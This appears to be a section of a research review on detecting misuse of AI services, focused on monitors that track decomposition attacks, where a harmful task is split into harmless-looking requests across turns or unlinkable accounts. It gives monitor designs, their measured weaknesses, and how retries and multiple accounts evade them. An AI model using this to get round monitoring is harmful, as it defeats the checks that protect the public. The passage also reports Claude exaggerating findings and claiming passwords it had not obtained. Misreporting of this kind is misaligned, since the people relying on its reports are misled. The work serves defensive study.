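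Another obstacle was practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like. People who used the models more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

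These findings limit what anyone can conclude from the multiple-choice biology questions that Brown and colleagues used to measure uplift. The work would be even harder outside the trial, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project.

However, the trial provides little evidence about people with more skill or better models. The participants used models from mid-2025, which now have much more capable successors. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. An expert might also have caught many of the errors that held the novices back.

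Getting from an answer to an action is also much easier when the model can act for itself. In the espionage campaign, Claude ran commands and extracted data, so the operators didn't need to learn how to carry out each step. They still had to check its work, because Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Claude could write and test guidance software for the weapons developers in Yemen, but they had to build and launch the rocket themselves. Their test launch appears to have failed, and they asked Claude why within hours.

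## Tests of monitors that read more than one request

Anthropic identified the 2025 espionage campaign by combining evidence from separate Claude sessions, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A *stateful monitor* is meant to do this while requests are still arriving, by evaluating each request together with earlier ones.

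### What a single subtask reveals

A guard model that sees only Ana's question about her sister's car has almost no evidence to judge it by, because anyone who shares the car might ask the same thing. Brown, who was also first author of the 2025 experiments on misuse uplift, and colleagues measured how much a guard model can tell from one subquestion. They split the biology questions that Claude had refused into subquestions and labelled these unsafe. They also split ordinary WMDP questions, which strong models answer, and labelled those subquestions safe. For comparison, they made jailbreak prompts from both sets of questions.

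The guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave every prompt a score. A provider using such scores has to choose a threshold for blocking, and a lower threshold catches more unsafe prompts but also blocks more safe ones. Plotting the share of unsafe prompts caught against the share of safe prompts blocked, at every threshold, produces a curve. Bosco and Srinivasan measured their detectors by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

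| Guard model | AUC, split requests | AUC, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The test conditions in the second row favor the defender, because the guard model trained on a fifth of the prompts and the rest came from the same attacks. It still detected split requests only slightly better than the version without this training detected jailbreaks.

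Both sets of questions concern hazardous biology, so the guard model couldn't tell them apart by topic. This makes the test harder than sorting ordinary traffic, but it resembles the decisions that matter most to students and researchers in the field. The labels record where a subquestion came from, not whether it is harmful. If a refused question and an answered one produced nearly the same subquestion, a detector could label both correctly only by luck.

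Activations measured in Llama 3 8B may explain why splitting works. Jailbreak prompts produced activations close to those for refused questions, while subquestions mostly produced activations close to those for answered ones. Splitting a question into more parts made the parts look more harmless.

### A record for each user

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect harmful users instead of harmful prompts. Their simplest monitor read a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked well when half of those requests were harmful, but missed harmful requests that were followed by enough harmless ones.

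Brown and colleagues' improved version keeps a record of each user's 30 most suspicious requests, as judged by the trained guard model. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the record and decides whether the user is misusing the service. They tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. With Llama 3 70B reading the record, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. With the much smaller guard model reading it, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the record seems to help mainly when the model reading it is good at connecting requests.

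The record also works less well when harmful requests are rare in a user's history, because the monitor then wrongly flags many more innocent users. One likely reason is that even an innocent user's long history has 30 most suspicious requests, and a toxicology student's may look worse than a careful attacker's. The record also depends on the guard model's scores for single subquestions, which are often wrong.

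### Monitors that follow one conversation

Many later monitors read a whole conversation, mainly to defend against jailbreaks that develop over several messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector needs the dialogue history to catch these jailbreaks.

*TRACE* (2026) gives each message a score that depends on the conversation so far. A message gets at least 3 if the conversation shows a harmful direction that no single message reveals, even if the latest question has a harmless answer. It gets 4 if an ordinary helpful answer would have to contain harmful material, and 5 if the harmful purpose has become obvious. The scoring rules forbid lowering a score because of a fictional or academic setting, or raising it because the topic is sensitive. A score of 3 is the hard case for a provider, because the earlier conversation looks harmful but the next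 answer would be acceptable by itself.

Researchers disagree about when a monitor should step in. In *THRD* (2026), one component judges the conversation's overall intent and another checks an answer after the user has received it. That check affects only the next turn, on the grounds that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a violation. TurnGate, the monitor Shen, Wei and colleagues present in *One Turn Too Late* (2026), instead judges the answer before the user sees it, looking for the earliest turn at which the answer would give the user enough to cause harm.

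TurnGate's approach could stop the last piece from getting out while leaving earlier, harmless turns alone. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service that checks finished answers must either make users wait or show them text it can't take back. The method in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a separate model, trained on conversations that people had labelled, which flags hidden malicious intent to the chat model but doesn't block anything itself. This reportedly reduced attack success by 51.2%.

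Two other designs target split tasks more directly. DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset of 4,641 tasks, came with a small monitor that builds up its judgement as a conversation proceeds. *Paranoid Monitors* (2026) separates tracking requests from judging them. In the version that Sun, Zhao and colleagues later built, one model writes a neutral note of what each request would enable, without deciding whether it is safe, and another model judges only the notes. This could keep persuasive wording in the requests from influencing the judge.

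Splitting a task hides little from a monitor that sees all the parts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues gave AI agents difficult security exercises, split into steps, and had GPT-4.1 mini monitor the agents. When all the steps were in one context (the text an agent has in front of it), the monitor caught nearly every attempt at modest false-alarm rates. When the steps were in separate contexts, as if they came from different accounts, it caught only about 20% of attempts.

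### Monitors that search across all traffic

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then turns the request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to group the request with earlier ones from any account. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This method relies on the steps of an attack having something in common, even when the attacker has disguised each one.

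The researchers hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. The new monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary one, measured by how many steps the attacker had taken, and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Over two months, testers with full access to the monitor tried to defeat it, and the researchers used the results to strengthen it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same prompt on several accounts.

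The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a commercial service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack. The harmless traffic also came from coding agents and web chats. It probably included few people whose legitimate security work resembled the attacks, and those people would be the easiest to accuse wrongly.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no account data. It treats all requests as one anonymous stream and uses two embeddings for each. The first measures ordinary similarity. If a new request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate copies its earlier decision, which keeps common harmless questions from causing false alarms. The second comes from a model trained to place fragments of the same harmful task close together, even when they look unrelated. TwinGate blocks a request whose second embedding is close enough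 to that of any earlier request.

Sun, Li and colleagues trained and tested TwinGate on parts of a dataset of 3.62 million requests, which includes 8,681 harmful tasks that several models split into fragments. On tasks that weren't in the training data, TwinGate caught more than 76%, meaning it blocked at least one fragment, while blocking under 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first fragment it blocked was on average number 2.65, so the attacker already had an average of 1.65 answers. Ana has only three questions, so that could be most of what she wants to know.

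In live tests, TwinGate reduced an automated attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%. Attackers who adapted to it, including some who knew fully how it worked, succeeded at most 18% of the time. The researchers also tested a monitor based on the DecomposedHarm work, which reads a sliding window of recent requests. It caught a fairly large share of harmful tasks but blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. The comparison puts this monitor at a disadvantage because it is meant for one person's conversation, not for all users' requests mixed together.

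TwinGate can handle 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, but it has to store past requests. One processor's memory holds about six million, which is about an hour of traffic at that rate. Merging similar entries let the system work nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the requests it had received. Detecting a person who spreads a task over weeks would still require a much larger memory, and Sun, Li and colleagues note that keeping requests indefinitely conflicts with users' privacy.

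### Why most flagged users would be innocent

A monitor with a low error rate can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are misusing it, and its monitor catches 80% of the misusers but wrongly flags 1% of the other users. It flags 80 misusers and 9,999 other people, so under 1% of those flagged are misusers. The table shows how this changes with the rate of wrong flags. The number of misusers is invented because nobody outside the providers knows the real number.

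| Other users wrongly flagged | Misusers flagged | Others flagged | Misusers among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.2% | 80 | 2,000 | 3.8% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

An AUC doesn't show this problem, because it measures how often a monitor scores a harmful case above a harmless one, regardless of how rare harmful cases are. Brown and colleagues' AUC of 0.86 is a clear improvement on 0.71, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would be usable when only one user in 10,000 is a misuser.

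A monitor's error rate per request also differs from its error rate per user. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests at random, someone who sends 50 requests a day has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block each day. In practice, most wrong blocks would probably affect people who work on sensitive subjects, so those people would be blocked far more often.

How much these false positives matter depends on what happens to flagged accounts. Banning 9,999 innocent people to remove 80 misusers would be indefensible, but having a more careful model review all 10,079 accounts would cost little. If that second check kept 90% of the misusers flagged and cleared 99% of the others, 72 misusers and about 100 innocent people would remain. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor has this kind of second stage. But the second check has to find evidence that the first one lacked, because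 a model that flags accounts for the same reasons will repeat the same mistakes.

### When the service can't link accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether any stateful monitor could stop decomposition if attackers use accounts that the service can't connect. (Bowen Sun is the first author of both this paper and *TwinGate*.)

Suppose three accounts ask Ana's assistant about the car, the back room and her flatmate's evening. In one case, all three belong to Ana. In the other, they belong to her sister's colleague, a regular customer of the restaurant and a friend of the flatmate, who have never met. The requests, accounts and times are identical, so a monitor must make the same decisions in both cases, but someone finds out about the party only in the first. The cases differ in whether anyone puts the answers together, which happens outside the service.

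No rule based on the requests alone can recover that fact. A better classifier wouldn't help, nor would reading or capping the model's activations, because all of these work from the same requests. The result resembles Glukhov and colleagues' theorem on information censorship, except that here the service can't tell whether several accounts belong to one user.

A monitor can still stop the attack by refusing some requests from everyone. Sun, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much this costs:

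lowest possible attack success = 1 − *B* / *D*

Here *B* is the average number of legitimate requests that the monitor may block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Suppose ten other people ask about the car, twenty about the flatmate and thirty about the back room. To be sure of stopping Ana while refusing as few other people as possible, the assistant must refuse everyone who asks about the car, so *D* is 10. If *B* is 1, the assistant can apply this rule only one time in ten, and Ana succeeds the other nine times.

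The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The task can be split into parts that are each acceptable alone, and the attacker can't complete it without the service.
- Legitimate users ask for the same parts, from accounts that look no different from the attacker's.
- The monitor has no evidence beyond the requests and the account data that the service can see.
- The attacker follows a fixed plan and makes one attempt at each part.

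If legitimate users have long-standing accounts that the service recognises, new accounts stand out. In the researchers' calculations for the most favourable case, a monitor could stop every attack while denying about 0.8% of the matching legitimate requests. But attackers can often get past the monitor if they can try again after a refusal. With denials limited to 1%, attack success in the same case rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Attackers know when an attempt has been refused, but the service doesn't learn whether it refused an attacker or an ordinary user.

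### The test on 91 tasks

To test this, Sun, Zhao and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks and ran them only in an isolated environment. Two commercial models refused every task when asked directly, and an unrestricted local model couldn't complete any of them alone. The tasks have 365 parts in total, for which the researchers collected 11,393 matched requests that ask for the same thing in a legitimate context.

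On the full set, a monitor would have to block at least 1,998 of the matched requests, or 17.5%, to stop every attack. If a provider is willing to block only 1%, or about 114 requests, and accounts reveal nothing useful, the formula gives an attack success rate of at least 94%, even for an ideal monitor.

The researchers tested ten policies, including one with no defence. A policy was acceptable only if it denied at most 1% of matched requests and at most 0.5% of other traffic. None stopped the attacks within those limits. The table gives results in percent for six of the policies, with one attempt per part. It covers 21 of the 91 tasks and 23 further tasks of kinds new to the monitors.

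| Policy | Attack success, 21 tasks | Matched requests denied | Attack success, 23 new tasks | Matched requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary, after DecomposedHarm | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Grouping across accounts, after Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Separate tracking and judging | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
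| Exact knowledge of every part, one record for all traffic | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

The running summary denied almost two-thirds of the legitimate requests on the new tasks, which undercuts its otherwise excellent results there. On those tasks, every policy that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

The last row is the most informative because that policy was given information no real monitor could get, namely exactly which part of which task each request would provide. It stopped every attack when it kept one record for all traffic, but it also treated unrelated people as a single attacker. When it kept a separate record for each account instead, it denied nobody but failed to stop any attacks. A reference policy that also had information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without denying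 any legitimate request, so this was the information the other policies lacked.

Most of the realistic monitors could recognise the relevant kind of request. Five of the eight scoring methods separated parts of the harmful tasks from unrelated traffic with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. But they could hardly distinguish an attacker's request from a legitimate one for the same part. The AUC for this comparison was between 0.49 and 0.54 after the researchers removed a phrase that appeared only in the legitimate requests.

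The zeros and hundreds in the table are weaker evidence against the original monitors because Sun, Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the designs. For four of them, they used a small judge model, with about 2 billion parameters, that read only the first 400 characters of each request. This cut off nearly all the legitimate requests before the question. Better versions might perform better, but they couldn't exceed the formula's limit where its assumptions hold.

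It is uncertain whether the assumptions hold in real traffic. Language models wrote the matched requests, and no public data show how often real users ask for the same parts as attackers or whether the two groups' accounts look alike. TwinGate's original test was easier in this respect because its harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, and most of them probably had little in common with the attacks. The monitors in the later study also did better when there were few matched requests. With about one matched request for each attack request, 40% of attacks on the new tasks got past the running summary at the first attempt, and 84% did with five attempts.

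### Verified identity and tiered access

Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs information from outside the requests, or a real cost for each new account. They suggest, but did not test, reliable links between accounts, payment checks, limits on the number of requests, and permissions that cover only particular tools or tasks.

Verifying users' identities would help most directly, because it makes it harder for one person to pose as several users. The whole task would then be in one user's record, where the per-user monitor that Brown and colleagues tested could detect it. They argue that even today a person who keeps changing accounts has to obtain new payment details, and may attract attention by doing so. They also suggest that providers could build on the identity checks banks already have to make.

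Identity checks would let a provider know exactly who asked every sensitive question. Many people have good reasons not to want this, such as patients with a stigmatised illness or journalists investigating a violent group. The checks also exclude people who lack the right documents. Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun, Zhao and colleagues also suggest, could reduce the first problem if they let people prove that they have only one account without revealing who they are.

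Tiered access lets everyone use the ordinary service and limits the checks to people who want detailed help with subjects such as malware or dangerous viruses. Only verified professionals get that help. This suits subjects with few legitimate users, because refusing everyone else blocks little legitimate work and the provider can check applicants individually.

It would also ease the base-rate problem. Suppose 10,000 of the million users apply for the restricted tier, including 80 of the 100 misusers. If the same monitor were applied only to these applicants, it would flag 64 misusers and about 99 others, so 39% of those flagged would be misusers, compared with under 1% when it monitors all users. But someone has to decide who counts as a professional. Employees of large institutions can easily prove their position, while independent security researchers, students and people in countries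 that the provider doesn't serve may not be able to.

There is little evidence from 2026 on how such controls work, and most of it concerns nationality and location, as with the suspension of Fable 5 and the biologists who got around Anthropic's regional limits. Some of the biologists used a reseller. In such cases the provider may see only the reseller's account, so identity checks would have to cover the reseller's customers too.

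Verifying someone's identity doesn't establish their intent, either. The biologists might well have passed a credential check and gained access to a restricted tier. Verification would mainly keep out novices and make people easier to hold responsible afterwards.

It also wouldn't link people who cooperate. If Ana's brother asks about the car and her cousin asks about the back room, each from a verified account, the assistant can't detect that they will compare answers. It also wouldn't link Ana's own questions if she put them to assistants from three companies, unless the companies shared their records, which would make the loss of privacy much greater.
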